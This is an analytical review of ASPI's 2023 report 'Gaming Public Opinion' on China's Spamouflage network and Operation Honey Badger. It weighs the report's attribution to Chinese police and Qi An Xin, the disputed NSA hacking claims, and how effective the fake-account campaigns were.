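# The 2023 ASPI report "Gaming Public Opinion" on Chinese covert influence operations online

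## What is the report, and what campaign did it uncover?

China's ruling Communist Party promotes its views abroad openly, through state broadcasters, newspapers and diplomats. Since 2019, social media companies and researchers have also accused the Chinese state of running large networks of fake accounts on foreign platforms. *Gaming public opinion*, by Albert Zhang with Tilla Hoja and Jasmine Latimore, is a study of this covert activity. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) published it on 26 April 2023. ASPI is a Canberra think tank founded in 2001 to give the Australian government ideas on defence and strategic policy. Zhang was an analyst and Hoja a researcher at ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre, and Latimore had been a research intern in 2022.

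ASPI's report is about what it calls "cyber-enabled influence operations", meaning planned online action to influence individuals, communities or governments. Platforms use a narrower term, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", for accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. Each of these accounts presents a persona, which is an invented or stolen identity. Attribution means identifying who is behind an operation, with a stated degree of confidence.

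The report has three parts. The first reviews the public evidence, including at least 51 reports of Chinese-linked operations published between August 2017 and December 2022. The second is a technical case study of a campaign nobody had described before, which ASPI calls Operation Honey Badger. The third discusses what the Communist Party wants from social media and makes seven recommendations to governments and platforms.

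### Funding and the charge of bias

The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office that countered foreign propaganda, paid for the project. ASPI disclosed the funding in the report's opening pages and stated that it "remains independent in the content of the research and in all editorial judgements". The reviewers included ASPI staff and unnamed outsiders from industry and government.

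Critics of ASPI think such funding biases its research on China. The Australian Citizens Party, a minor political party, argued this in August 2023, citing the American money, the anonymous reviewers and what it considered very low standards of evidence. The party had a stake in the matter, since ASPI had written a few weeks earlier that Chinese-linked bots were promoting the party's views. Still, the conflict of interest is unusually direct here, because the United States government paid for the study and the campaign in the case study accused the United States of hacking.

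Funding may well affect which subjects a think tank chooses and how strongly it words its conclusions, but it doesn't change the content of archived sources. The report's notes link to archived copies of many of the posts, company pages and police announcements it relies on, so readers can check them. The totals are harder to check because ASPI published counts and examples but not the full list of posts.

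### Spamouflage

ASPI tied the new campaign to Spamouflage, a pro-Beijing network of fake and hijacked accounts active since 2017. Its first known target was Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman and critic of the Communist Party. Zhang and colleagues think the American news site The Daily Beast was probably the first to report on the network, in October 2017, when it described a swarm of Twitter accounts attacking Guo.

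The network became more widely known in August 2019, during the mass protests in Hong Kong. Twitter disclosed 936 accounts, part of a larger network of around 200,000; Facebook, now Meta, removed five accounts, seven pages and three groups; and Google removed 210 YouTube channels. A month later, the social media analytics firm Graphika described the same activity across several platforms. It named the network "Spamouflage Dragon" because the accounts had posted mostly spam before they turned to politics, and the name was later shortened to "Spamouflage". The cybersecurity firm Mandiant calls the network Dragonbridge and says it was already using that name in client reports in June 2019.

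Twitter and Meta, the two companies that attributed the network in 2019, did so in different terms. Twitter cited "reliable evidence" of a state-backed operation. Meta reported links to "individuals associated with the Chinese government", a weaker finding because such people might act without orders. Neither company named an agency. Outsiders cannot see the platforms' sign-in records, so later researchers have mostly looked for similarities between new accounts and ones that a platform has already attributed.

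### Operation Honey Badger

The campaign began in 2021 and was still running when the report came out. Its accounts claimed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, were recklessly hacking China and other countries. ASPI took the campaign's name from a browser tab in a screenshot that one account had posted by accident, and thought it "possible" that Chinese agencies used the name themselves. It also linked some of the accounts, with varying confidence, to the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's national police ministry, and to internet commentators, whom Chinese authorities employ to steer online discussion. These commentators may have worked for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the country's internet.

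ASPI searched by hand and with Meltwater, a commercial monitoring service. For the period from 1 January 2022 to 1 January 2023 it collected:

| Where | Posts |
|---|---|
| Twitter | 3,560 |
| Website forums | 209 |
| Reddit | 126 |
| Sina Weibo (Chinese microblog) | 71 |
| Blogs | 37 |
| Facebook | 10 |

That makes about 4,000 posts, nearly nine in ten of them on Twitter. Twitter's share may be due as much to how easy the site was to search at the time as to where the operators put their effort.

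The posts described the United States as a "cyber hegemon" that hacked its own allies, posed as a victim, and used the CLOUD Act, a law on access to data held by American technology companies, to control the world's data. Some criticised domestic surveillance by the US immigration service. Many repeated details of PRISM, the NSA programme that the former contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Others urged readers to take Chinese security companies' reports seriously, and a few promoted the "360 Security Brain", a product of the Chinese firm Qihoo 360. Typical hashtags were #USCyberHegemony, #EspionageEmpire and Chinese equivalents. Posting peaked right after 23 February 2022, when Pangu Lab, a Chinese research team, accused an NSA-linked group of a decade of hacking.

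Several signs connected these accounts to Spamouflage. The accounts posed as Western women, used AI-generated profile photos, and posted mostly during the Beijing working week. They also shared material from earlier Spamouflage campaigns, including a fake report on the origins of Covid-19 and cartoons of Guo Wengui. ASPI searched Chinese platforms for the same screenshots and phrases and found more than 200 additional accounts. The screenshots had attracted little attention on Western sites, so ordinary Chinese users were unlikely to have copied them from there.

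Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Spammers everywhere use stock portraits and artificial faces. The Australian Citizens Party pointed out that Western Australia shares Beijing's time zone, as do Singapore and the Philippines. An earlier ASPI analysis of Spamouflage accounts that harassed women of Asian descent partly answers this objection. Those accounts were also far less active from 30 April to 4 May, a Chinese public holiday, according to *Smart Asian women are the new targets of CCP global online repression*, an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist.

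The accounts' histories are more persuasive evidence than the timing of their posts. Some of the accounts accusing the United States had previously taken part in Spamouflage campaigns against Guo and against reporters of Asian descent. Others appeared in a dataset that Twitter released in October 2022 on an operation from mainland China, so Twitter, which had access to internal data, had already linked them to that operation. The Strategist also reported in November 2022 that accounts that harassed women had earlier shared #USCyberHegemony.

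### Official voices and fake ones

While the fake accounts posted, Chinese companies and officials made the same accusations under their own names. Pangu Lab belongs to Qi An Xin, a large and partly state-owned Chinese cybersecurity company. In September 2022, Qihoo 360 and China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has military ties. The Foreign Ministry then complained formally to the US Embassy, as The Record's *Beijing rebukes U.S. over alleged cyberattack on Chinese university* reported.

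Between 2015 and 2022, Chinese companies published at least 16 reports accusing American advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, long-running hacking groups usually tied to a state. Earlier clusters of these reports came about a year after major leaks of American secrets, but the 2022 cluster followed no such leak, which ASPI found odd. During 2022, Foreign Ministry spokespeople commented on US hacking at least 13 times, state media ran at least 23 articles about it in English, and diplomatic and government accounts tweeted or retweeted about it at least 103 times.

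These numbers show a public campaign, but governments routinely air their grievances, and the numbers alone do not link the fake accounts to the officials. Zhang and colleagues tried to show the connection with an example. They wrote that T-House, the opinion section of the state broadcaster CGTN, posted a tweet "generated by" a fake account called Lori Gutierrez, and that China's consul-general in Karachi later repeated it.

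The caption to the report's illustration gives the opposite order, with T-House posting at 3:38 pm, the fake account at 4:32 pm and the consul-general at 11:12 pm. The identification numbers in the tweets' links, which encode the time of posting, confirm this order and give times of 05:38, 06:32 and 13:12 UTC on 14 September 2022. The caption's times therefore match Canberra time, not the Chinese time zone it states. State media posted first and the fake account copied it. An earlier covert post could have supplied the wording, but ASPI did not produce one. The example is good evidence that a fake account amplified state media, but it does not support the more serious claim that official accounts "often directly amplified" material from fake ones.

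Outside research offers stronger evidence of coordination on the official side. In *China's Cyber Revenge* (2024), the American security company SentinelOne examined the accusations independently and found that some Chinese security firms now coordinate the timing of their reports with government agencies and state media. It also found that Global Times, a state newspaper, mentioned the NSA twice in 2021, neither time about hacking, and 24 times in connection with hacking in 2022.

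### Were the hacking claims true?

Evidence that the posts were covertly coordinated does not show whether their allegations against the United States were true, because a government can also use fake accounts to spread a true story. ASPI addressed only the coordination. It said that it could not verify the activities of US intelligence agencies, but that the way the posts were spread "strongly suggests an influence operation". ASPI's own summary in The Strategist, *CCP's increasingly sophisticated cyber-enabled influence operation* (2023), referred to "unverified claims".

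Pangu Lab supported its accusation with a 50-page technical report, which SecurityWeek's *Chinese Researchers Detail Linux Backdoor of NSA-Linked Equation Group* summarised. The report analysed a Linux backdoor and attributed it to the Equation Group, hackers whom others had long linked to the NSA. OODA Loop's *Chinese Company Outs U.S. Cyber Espionage and Sends a Message* explains that Pangu made this attribution because it had found private keys that unlocked the backdoor. Pangu alleged that the group had used the backdoor against about 45 countries, including Japan and Germany.

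Zhang and colleagues objected that the technical indicators had been public for years and that hackers from North Korea, Russia and China had imitated them. They cited Netresec, a Swedish network security company that found several errors in Pangu's report, and Ben Read of Mandiant. Read had told Matt Burgess of Wired, for *The Mystery of China's Sudden Warnings About U.S. Hackers* (2022), that the Chinese reports seemed to contain mostly older information, from Snowden or the Shadow Brokers, a group that published NSA hacking tools in 2016 and 2017. The accusation could still be true. A leaked NSA tool on a Chinese server is some reason to suspect the NSA, but a much weaker one if the intrusion came after the leak, when anyone could have copied the tool.

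Later analysis has mostly added to the doubts about China's evidence. SentinelOne concluded that Chinese reports recycled leaked American documents until 2023, and that from the middle of that year the accusations appeared in state media without technical evidence. In July 2023, Global Times carried claims that the United States had hacked earthquake sensors in Wuhan, citing a report that was still unpublished when SentinelOne wrote its analysis. SentinelOne suspected that secrecy laws prevent Chinese companies from releasing their data. If so, the companies may have real findings that they cannot publish.

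In at least one case, China's virus response centre distorted research outright, to deflect American accusations against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group found inside US infrastructure. In *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up*, Valentin Weber (2025) of the German Council on Foreign Relations writes that the centre misrepresented the work of two US companies in April 2024 to present the group as ordinary criminals.

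The university case looks somewhat stronger. Lina Lau (2025), an Australian investigator of Chinese hacking who writes as inversecos, collected the Chinese technical publications on it in *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China's lense*. SecurityWeek reported her view that they give a clear picture of how Chinese investigators work, though no independent source had verified the allegations. When The Washington Times (2025) asked the NSA about her account, a senior official criticised Chinese hacking and did not deny the intrusion. The lack of a denial is weak evidence that the intrusion happened, because spy agencies rarely confirm or deny anything.

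Beijing has continued to accuse the United States of hacking. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*). That October, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, accused the NSA of hacking the national time centre. The ministry claimed to have evidence but did not include it in the announcement (Fortune, 2025). The Foreign Ministry was still citing that case in August 2026, when it called the United States a "hacking empire" (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

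The specific incidents that Operation Honey Badger publicised remain unproven, although there is little dispute that American agencies spy on China. The Snowden documents are public, and the CIA's deputy director implied as much in September 2026, according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026).

### Why run such a campaign?

ASPI inferred two main motives for the campaign. It was "probably" meant to help Chinese cybersecurity companies expand in Southeast Asia and in countries taking part in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It was "possibly" also meant to counter accusations of Chinese hacking. ASPI added that fear of American hacking could help justify new cybersecurity laws to the Chinese public.

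The argument for a commercial motive is that Chinese state hackers had targeted Southeast Asian governments, making them wary of Chinese suppliers, and suspicion had already slowed the foreign expansion of the telecommunications company Huawei. Stories about an American threat could distract from the Chinese one and promote Chinese firms, which claim to detect American intrusions that US firms hesitate to disclose. The posts promoting company reports and products are consistent with this motive, and a month after Pangu's report, Qi An Xin showed its products to 20 military attachés from 18 Middle Eastern and African countries. But this is an inference from content and timing that no document confirms, and the hashtags ASPI lists are in English and Chinese, with none in Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese. Martijn Grooten, a cybersecurity specialist quoted by Motherboard, offered a more modest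 commercial explanation in 2022, that Pangu may simply have been publishing what its customers wanted to hear.

Zhang and colleagues argued that the campaign invites people to see American and Chinese hacking as morally equivalent, which blunts American criticism. They thought the company reports and the official response were probably a reaction to a joint accusation by the United States and its allies over the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email software. They date that accusation to August 2021, but it came on 19 July. The Los Angeles Times' *China rejects Microsoft hacking charges, accuses U.S. of cyberespionage* (2021) reported that China was complaining of American cyberattacks by the next day.

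The covert posts had started earlier. On 4 June 2021, a Facebook account probably linked to Spamouflage claimed that the United States was using its technology to spy on the world, and ASPI took this as a sign that the message first served some other purpose. The campaign later expanded on a state media article about American "hegemony" and eavesdropping. The report's text dates that article to March 2021, but a note dates it to 3 June, the day before the Facebook post. If the note is right, the account may just have been following the state media line at the time.

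Outside analysts have emphasized diplomacy more than ASPI did. SentinelOne traces the media campaign to the July 2021 accusation. Its consultant Dakota Cary says in Dark Reading's *China's Dogged Campaign to Portray Itself as Victim of US Hacking* that China hopes to change world opinion about its own hacking by appearing as the victim. Megha Pardhi saw the campaign as a warning to third countries that alliance with Washington would not protect them from American spying, according to her comments to Wired, reproduced in the Takshashila Institution's *Megha Padhi quoted in WIRED on US-China Cyberespionage*. Consistent with these readings, Weber found that China tends merely to deny or ignore an accusation when Japan, Taiwan or Germany makes it alone, but to launch counter-accusations when they act together with the United States.

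## Who did the report say was responsible, and has later evidence agreed?

ASPI concluded that Chinese police were probably among the main actors behind Spamouflage, and that hired commentators or a contractor may have done most of the posting. Its most specific evidence came from Yancheng, a city in Jiangsu province.

### The trail to Yancheng

ASPI's attribution started from 200 or more extra accounts it had found on Chinese platforms, including Weibo, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the news app Toutiao. The clearest link between these accounts and the ones on Western platforms was that both had posted the same screenshot of an article called "One of the diseases of American hegemony: the door of wiretapping that never closes". Some of the accounts on Chinese platforms also called Gu Bo, a Voice of America journalist in the United States, a traitor. Almost all the Weibo posts appeared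 during Beijing business hours, with a gap for lunch between noon and 2 pm.

In 2022 the major Chinese platforms began labelling users with a location based on their internet address, partly to stop people from posing as locals. These labels placed the accounts in Jiangsu, Hong Kong, Beijing and other regions. ASPI used Meltwater's location tools to trace another 28 posts to four cities: eight to Yancheng, eight to Nanjing, seven to Zhenjiang and five to Beijing. The first three are all in Jiangsu, so the counts point to that province but not to Yancheng in particular.

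ASPI focused on Yancheng because of a few careless users. The Washington Post found the last two accounts in this table after ASPI gave it a list of suspected Weibo accounts.

| Account | Link to Yancheng | Link to police |
|---|---|---|
| "The ideal of a small orange" (Weibo) | Used Weibo's check-in function there | Posted on police-related topics |
| "Yui Aragaki" (Zhihu) | Called it "my hometown" | None |
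| "Chihuahua Yeah Chihuahua" (Toutiao) | Followed only the city's traffic police | The same |
| "Daddy68910361" (Toutiao) | None, but labelled Jiangsu | Followed only the MPS and a police newspaper's account |
| "Big Ladle 5776" (Weibo) | None, but labelled Jiangsu | Profile photo appeared to be a police officer's selfie |
| "User7763546981" (Weibo) | Profile photo matched a police station in Jianhu County, Yancheng | The same |

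The check-in is good evidence that one operator was in Yancheng, but not that this person worked for the police. The Zhihu account has a longer history. Before January 2022, its user had liked answers about primary school teachers' pay in two Yancheng counties and saved articles about self-study exams in Jiangsu. Nobody would have had much reason to fake this activity. But the propaganda on the account dates from September 2022 or earlier, and Spamouflage is known for buying and hijacking accounts, so someone else could have been using it by then. The original user could also have moved away from Yancheng.

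The two Toutiao accounts are more suggestive. "Chihuahua Yeah Chihuahua" had published six articles, all on American surveillance, and none had more than seven readers. A resident might well follow the traffic police for road news, but probably not from an account used only for propaganda. But a commentator working for another local office could also have followed police accounts, perhaps to raise their follower numbers.

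The innocent explanation is that the two Weibo accounts belonged to real police officers, or admirers of the police, who were sharing posts they agreed with. Both accounts only forwarded material from others. Anyone could also have copied the photograph of the police station, and ASPI's comparison picture came from Sohu, a public web portal. But neither account had posted anything personal, and a picture of a local police station is a strange choice for an outsider.

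The clues are stronger together because two teams of investigators found them across three platforms. But they involve six of more than 200 accounts, and only two of those six point specifically to Yancheng's police.

### Officers or hired commentators?

Zhang and colleagues thought that police officers were "likely" to have coordinated campaigns, created content and run some accounts. They considered it "highly unlikely" that officers controlled all the accounts, because most posts appeared during business hours. Earlier research on leaked emails from a Chinese district propaganda office had found that officials who commented covertly online usually did so outside working hours. People who posted during the working day were therefore more likely to have been hired to do so. ASPI thought the CAC's Yancheng office had "possibly" employed them as internet commentators, or that a commercial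 firm had.

Local news reports confirm that the Yancheng CAC uses commentators, and in 2019 it won an award for guiding public opinion. ASPI also thought the Zhihu user was probably a part-time student, and so unlikely to have the degree that most public service jobs require. The evidence for a commercial firm is thinner. Yancheng's police had a contract with Smart Starlight, a Beijing company, but it was for monitoring online opinion, not posting.

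The best evidence of an organised workforce is the leaked screenshot that gave the campaign its name. A browser tab in the image showed a spreadsheet titled "XX Operation Honey Badger … diffusion work report". Chinese government templates often use "XX" as a placeholder for the name of a city, so units in several cities may have been filling in the same form. The title suggests that people had to report how widely they had spread the material. But it doesn't name an agency, and a contractor might file the same kind of report with a client.

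The argument from office hours assumes that running fake accounts was not part of an officer's ordinary job. US prosecutors allege that the MPS assigned a group of officers to a task force that ran fake accounts, and rewarded those who operated several without detection, according to the US Department of Justice's April 2023 press release *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*. Those officers could also post during business hours, so the timing cannot distinguish them from hired commentators.

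### How confident was ASPI?

The report's certainty about who was responsible varies by claim. Its opening summary calls it "possible" that some Spamouflage operators belong to the Yancheng Public Security Bureau. The key findings say more broadly that the research "suggests" some operators behind the campaign are affiliated with the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) or are commentators hired by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The case study says the MPS, alone or with local CAC offices, "is likely to have hired" commentators.

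In their strongest wording, Zhang and colleagues write that the Yancheng evidence, added to the earlier attributions by Twitter and Meta, "strongly indicates" that public security bureaus are "probably some of the key actors" behind Spamouflage. Yet one paragraph earlier they admit that they lacked enough public evidence "to say with full confidence" that people from the Yancheng bureau or the MPS were directly operating accounts.

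These statements are compatible, since it is easier to establish that some police were involved than to identify the bureau. But "strongly indicates" overstates the report's evidence. Neither Twitter nor Meta had pointed to the police. The other support comes from the subjects of earlier campaigns. The sustained attacks on Guo Wengui started five days after Interpol issued a notice for him at China's request, and some accounts in Twitter's 2019 disclosure quoted the Beijing police. These subjects make police involvement plausible, but a propaganda office could also run a campaign in support of the police.

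ASPI's launch-day article in The Strategist was easier to misread. It said some operators were "likely" affiliated with the Yancheng bureau or the MPS, or were commentators hired by the CAC. Only one of the three needs to be true for the claim to hold, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that Yancheng's police were likely responsible.

### Qi An Xin

The case against Qi An Xin, Pangu Lab's owner, is much weaker, and the report's wording is unclear. According to the key findings, the company "appears at times it may be supporting" the operation. According to a later passage, the evidence "might suggest" that the company "is probably supporting" the party's online influence operations by providing digital services and creating propaganda material.

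In January 2019, Qi An Xin, then called 360 Enterprise Security Group, signed a cooperation agreement with the Yancheng police. The company promised cybersecurity services, technical services and training for officers, and the two sides opened two joint centres. ASPI thought the company "probably" kept the agreement after it separated from Qihoo 360 later that year. The agreement does connect Qi An Xin to the right city, but over 40 per cent of the company's main revenue came from government and law enforcement. A company with such customers would deal with many police forces, whether or not it ran propaganda for any of them.

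The most direct clue is a graphic posted by a fake account called "News view". It was a map from Pangu Lab's report on the NSA, but with the legend below the map instead of beside it, a new heading and a dark border on one side. ASPI found similar layouts only in Chinese media articles, and none of those had the border. ASPI suggested that the picture might be a screenshot taken while Pangu Lab was making the graphic, which would connect the lab to the fake accounts. Alternatively, the operator might have pasted a published image into a word processor and taken a screenshot of it, which ASPI thought "seems cumbersome". But this second explanation fits the operators' habits well, because ASPI had also found that they made images by taking screenshots of their desktops, including one of an article in a word processor.

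Other clues are even weaker. Some posts used a green and yellow logo that Qi An Xin had once shared with Qihoo 360, but by 2022 the two companies had been separate for about three years, so the logo pointed to Qihoo. ASPI also quoted a speech in which Qi An Xin's chairman, Qi Xiangdong, called chaos arising from online opinion a public hazard. ASPI considered this and another official's remarks strong evidence that the company intended to manipulate opinion, but a security executive might describe online rumours this way without planning to spread any.

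Qi An Xin stood to gain if foreign governments worried about American hacking. ASPI pointed to a 70 million yuan contract that the company won in an unnamed country for monitoring advanced hacking groups, and to a later contract worth about US$20 million. The company won the first contract in December 2021, two months before Pangu published its accusation against the NSA, so that accusation cannot explain it. Standing to gain also gave Qi An Xin a motive but doesn't prove it was responsible, and Qihoo 360 had the same motive.

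The most alarming claim was that Qi An Xin could plant false information about hacking groups among its foreign clients. The key findings mention only a "capacity" to do this, while the case study describes the company as "possibly seeding disinformation". In the detailed discussion, ASPI considers what could happen "hypothetically" if Qi An Xin monitored hackers for Indonesia's government. ASPI documented no case of the company misleading a client.

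### The hackers known as APT41

In an appendix, ASPI explored "possible" connections between Spamouflage and APT41, a Chinese hacking group that it associated with the Ministry of State Security. On 26 September 2022, ASPI sent tracking links to six Reddit accounts that were "highly likely" to be part of Operation Honey Badger. The links recorded the internet address of any device that opened them.

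ASPI recorded 24 visits in mid-November. It counted 24 unique IP addresses, but its table lists one twice, so there were 23. Almost all belonged to proxy networks, which hide where a user is. The timing of the visits and the software used suggest automated traffic, although operators covering their tracks could also have used proxies. Seventeen visits came within five hours, through addresses in seven countries. One visitor's software identified itself as "Spider_Bot/3.0", and another's as a version of Chrome from about 2010. Automated services that check links for malware or index web pages can produce this kind of traffic.

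The supposed connection to APT41 depends on one of these addresses. In December 2021 a British security company detected it scanning for a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. APT41 exploited that flaw, but so did many other hackers. The address was also an exit point for Tor, an anonymity network, so traffic from unrelated users could come from it. ASPI argued that the address carried so little traffic that a single actor must have reserved it, but acknowledged that it "couldn't verify" a link to APT41. Even if APT41 used the address in 2021, someone else could have used it eleven months later.

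Spamouflage accounts did try to protect APT41's reputation. They rewrote a news article about the group's attacks on American state governments to say that "US-backed" hackers had attacked Russia and that Qi An Xin had discovered it. In October 2022 they flooded the hashtag #APT41 with accusations against the United States. These posts show that the operators wanted to deflect blame from Chinese hackers. The Chinese state shares that interest, so the operators could have had it without any contact with the hackers.

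### Evidence from outside ASPI

The strongest support for police involvement appeared on 17 April 2023, nine days before ASPI's report, when a federal court in Brooklyn unsealed a complaint accusing 34 MPS officers of harassing Chinese nationals in the United States. Prosecutors alleged that the officers belonged to the 912 Special Project Working Group, which was based in an MPS building in Beijing and created thousands of personas on Twitter and other sites. Ministry headquarters allegedly chose the topics, which included Covid-19, Hong Kong and the killing of George Floyd. According to the US Department of Justice, investigators also obtained a guide that taught new members how to set up fake accounts and avoid appearing to flood a platform.

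These allegations are unlikely to be tested at trial because the officers are believed to be in China and remain at large. In a note, ASPI wrote that the officers were "possibly operating some of the personas" in Spamouflage.

Goto and Seto (2025), researchers at the Japanese defence ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies, examined the court documents in *The Chinese Ministry of Public Security as an External Influence Agency*. They found that the task force's alleged campaigns partly overlapped with Spamouflage's in their targets, timing and techniques. The documents also describe police agencies in more than 15 provinces and other jurisdictions sending officers to the project, so it could have included Yancheng. However, Goto and Seto cite ASPI for Yancheng's role, so their study does not independently confirm the claim.

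Meta came to a similar conclusion about the police in August 2023, when it attributed Spamouflage to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" (quoted in OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"*, 2024). This attribution is more specific than Meta's 2019 finding, and it is stronger evidence than another outside comparison of posts would be. But "associated with" could describe contractors as well as officers, and it doesn't establish who gave the orders.

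Internal documents from the contractor i-Soon, leaked online in February 2024, provided evidence about how Chinese police buy hacking services. In a leaked list of 32 contracts, 18 were classified as public security work. A US indictment unsealed in March 2025 charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers over hacking between 2016 and 2023. Prosecutors alleged that the company had worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MPS or the Ministry of State Security. Goto and Seto write that i-Soon also supplied the police with a tool for influence operations that could hack Twitter accounts.

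The i-Soon material supports ASPI's general view that police and private companies work together, but it weakens part of the argument about Qi An Xin. ASPI reasoned that hijacking accounts and hiding their origins required sophisticated technical help, and proposed Qi An Xin as a likely source. According to the indictment, the police had another supplier for at least some of this work.

By 2025 Goto and Seto considered it "almost certain" that the MPS had begun online influence operations by some point between about 2017 and 2020. They left open how much freedom local police have and whether Beijing controls particular operations. The local bureau in Yancheng could have acted on national orders or on its own initiative, or it could have had no involvement.

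In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that it had shut down the ChatGPT account of a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement. The user had been editing status reports, apparently the police's own, on "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) also carried a denial.

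The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user returned weeks later with prompts indicating that the operation had gone ahead, CyberScoop reported. All of this came from a single account, and officials may exaggerate their achievements when reporting to superiors. But OpenAI found real posts with similar hashtags and memes, according to Taiwan News, so at least some of the activity was real. The status reports also resemble the "diffusion work report" in the Honey Badger screenshot, but similar office routines don't show that the same people wrote them.

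## Had the operations become more sophisticated and effective, including against US politics?

ASPI wrote that China's covert operations online had become "increasingly sophisticated and increasingly effective". By 2023 they had clearly grown in scale and variety. There was much less evidence that they changed public opinion, and the earlier research ASPI listed seldom found real people paying attention to them. They did more harm to the individual critics they harassed.

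### How the network grew

Zhang and colleagues based their account of Spamouflage's growth mostly on the 51 earlier reports. At first, its accounts posted mainly in English and Mandarin. ASPI listed nine languages they added later, including Russian, Urdu, Filipino and German, and cited evidence that the network used at least 40 platforms. The network's topics had widened from Chinese police matters to military and foreign affairs, and it responded to news faster.

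The personas had also become more local. In 2022, fake accounts attacked Western companies that mine or process rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. Some posed as Texas residents, because the Australian company Lynas planned a processing plant there. The network then targeted a Canadian and an American company that had announced new production, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In Australia, accounts promoted fringe parties, alleged political corruption and argued about AUKUS, the country's defence pact with Britain and the United States. One of them, "Erin Chew", copied the identity of a real woman who works for the Asian Australian Alliance, an advocacy network.

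Warren, Linvill and colleagues at Clemson University also found that Spamouflage had grown. Their paper, *The 5-year Spam*, combined 14 earlier reports with new cases from late 2022. Spamouflage had started with two or three topics and now covered at least a dozen, and it had spread from Twitter, Facebook and YouTube to well over a hundred platforms and websites. The operators kept their old tactics as they adopted new ones, and gave up only one topic, the Hong Kong protests. Several of the 14 reports were ASPI's own, so the two studies rely partly on the same evidence.

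Much of this growth was in quantity, though, and the spread of languages is weaker evidence of change than it seems. ASPI's 2019 study of the network had already found tweets in Indonesian, Arabic, Korean, Japanese and Russian, according to Warren and colleagues. Some of the accounts had previously been used for spam, which may explain the variety.

The operators were also careless. ASPI described unedited videos apparently filmed on a phone. In April 2022 it studied at least 80 accounts attacking Japan's military and the Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, and found faulty hashtags, incomplete links and tweets that contained the operators' instructions. This doesn't fit a pattern of steady improvement, since Appendix 2, which lists the 51 studies, calls these accounts "poorly operated" but describes the ones Twitter disclosed in 2019 as "sophisticated".

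On the other hand, the network kept returning with new accounts even though platforms spend heavily on removing fake ones. ASPI reasonably took this as a sign of money and technical skill. The people who supplied the accounts may have been more competent than the people who wrote the posts.

### Persuading an audience

An influence operation can succeed by persuading people, burying what others say, or frightening critics into silence. ASPI's claim that better capabilities had "driven the network's increasing impact on public opinion" is mainly about persuasion, which requires at least that real people see the posts.

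Appendix 2 gives little sign that the operations had become more effective. About half of its entries record low engagement, or engagement that came mostly from other fake accounts. Most of the others give no clear measure of the audience. Engagement also shows no obvious upward trend, since researchers reported that it was poor in April 2020 and again in November 2022.

Only three entries clearly describe an operation reaching real users. The first concerns influencers from the Uyghur, Kazakh and other minorities, who repeated state messages to millions of followers. These influencers were real people, so their popularity is not evidence of how well fake accounts performed. The second is Graphika's finding in February 2021 that Spamouflage was putting more work into some personas and reaching genuine users outside China. The third is a Cardiff University study of accounts that posted about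 American politics.

The campaigns that ASPI presented as signs of progress didn't do much better. Some of the accounts attacking rare-earth companies exchanged messages with apparently real people, but interaction was low on every platform, and Mandiant considered the campaign only partially effective. ASPI said the accounts in the Australian campaign attracted more organic engagement than earlier ones, but it gave no figures, and the earlier accounts had attracted so little that even a large relative increase could be small in absolute terms.

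ASPI had two replies to this kind of objection. The first was that the best operations had probably escaped detection, so public research underestimates what China can do. This may well be true, but undetected operations are not evidence that effectiveness is increasing. The second was that studies of impact often misunderstand an operation's purpose and so measure the wrong effect. This argument is stronger, because much of what Spamouflage posts seems poorly designed to persuade anyone.

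### Burying other speech

Warren and colleagues found that real users hardly engaged with Spamouflage's posts, and suggested that the aim may be to overwhelm a discussion so that others cannot take part normally. In hashtag flooding, the network posts heavily under a hashtag that critics are using, so that searches for it return mostly the network's posts. The operators did this to #GenocideGames during the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics and to #XinjiangCotton during criticism of forced labour in Xinjiang. In August 2022, shortly before a Communist Party congress, they filled #JadeMovement with material about Guo Wengui. ASPI took this as an attempt to drown out calls from overseas Chinese to overthrow Xi Jinping.

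The operators also imitate their critics. In October 2022, more than 400 accounts appeared on Twitter posing as Intrusion Truth, a group that exposes Chinese hackers. Fake accounts can also mass-report a critic's posts to the platform. Ohlberg (2026) describes such methods as "de facto censorship" in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank.

How well flooding works is harder to establish. The Clemson study counted 69,803 tweets between 18 and 31 August 2022, about 5,000 a day, that used a Chinese hashtag urging Taiwan's president and other leaders to surrender. But nearly all of these tweets, and perhaps all, came from Spamouflage accounts. There was little other conversation under the hashtag to bury, so the count shows how much the network posted but not whether the flooding had any effect.

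Another case provides better evidence. In September 2022 the human rights group Safeguard Defenders published a report on unofficial Chinese police stations abroad. Fake accounts then repeated the words "Chinese transnational policing" so often that Twitter banned the phrase, which also prevented real users from using it to discuss the report. Zhang observed this at the time, and the Clemson study cites the observation. If Zhang was right, the spam worked by triggering Twitter's own defences.

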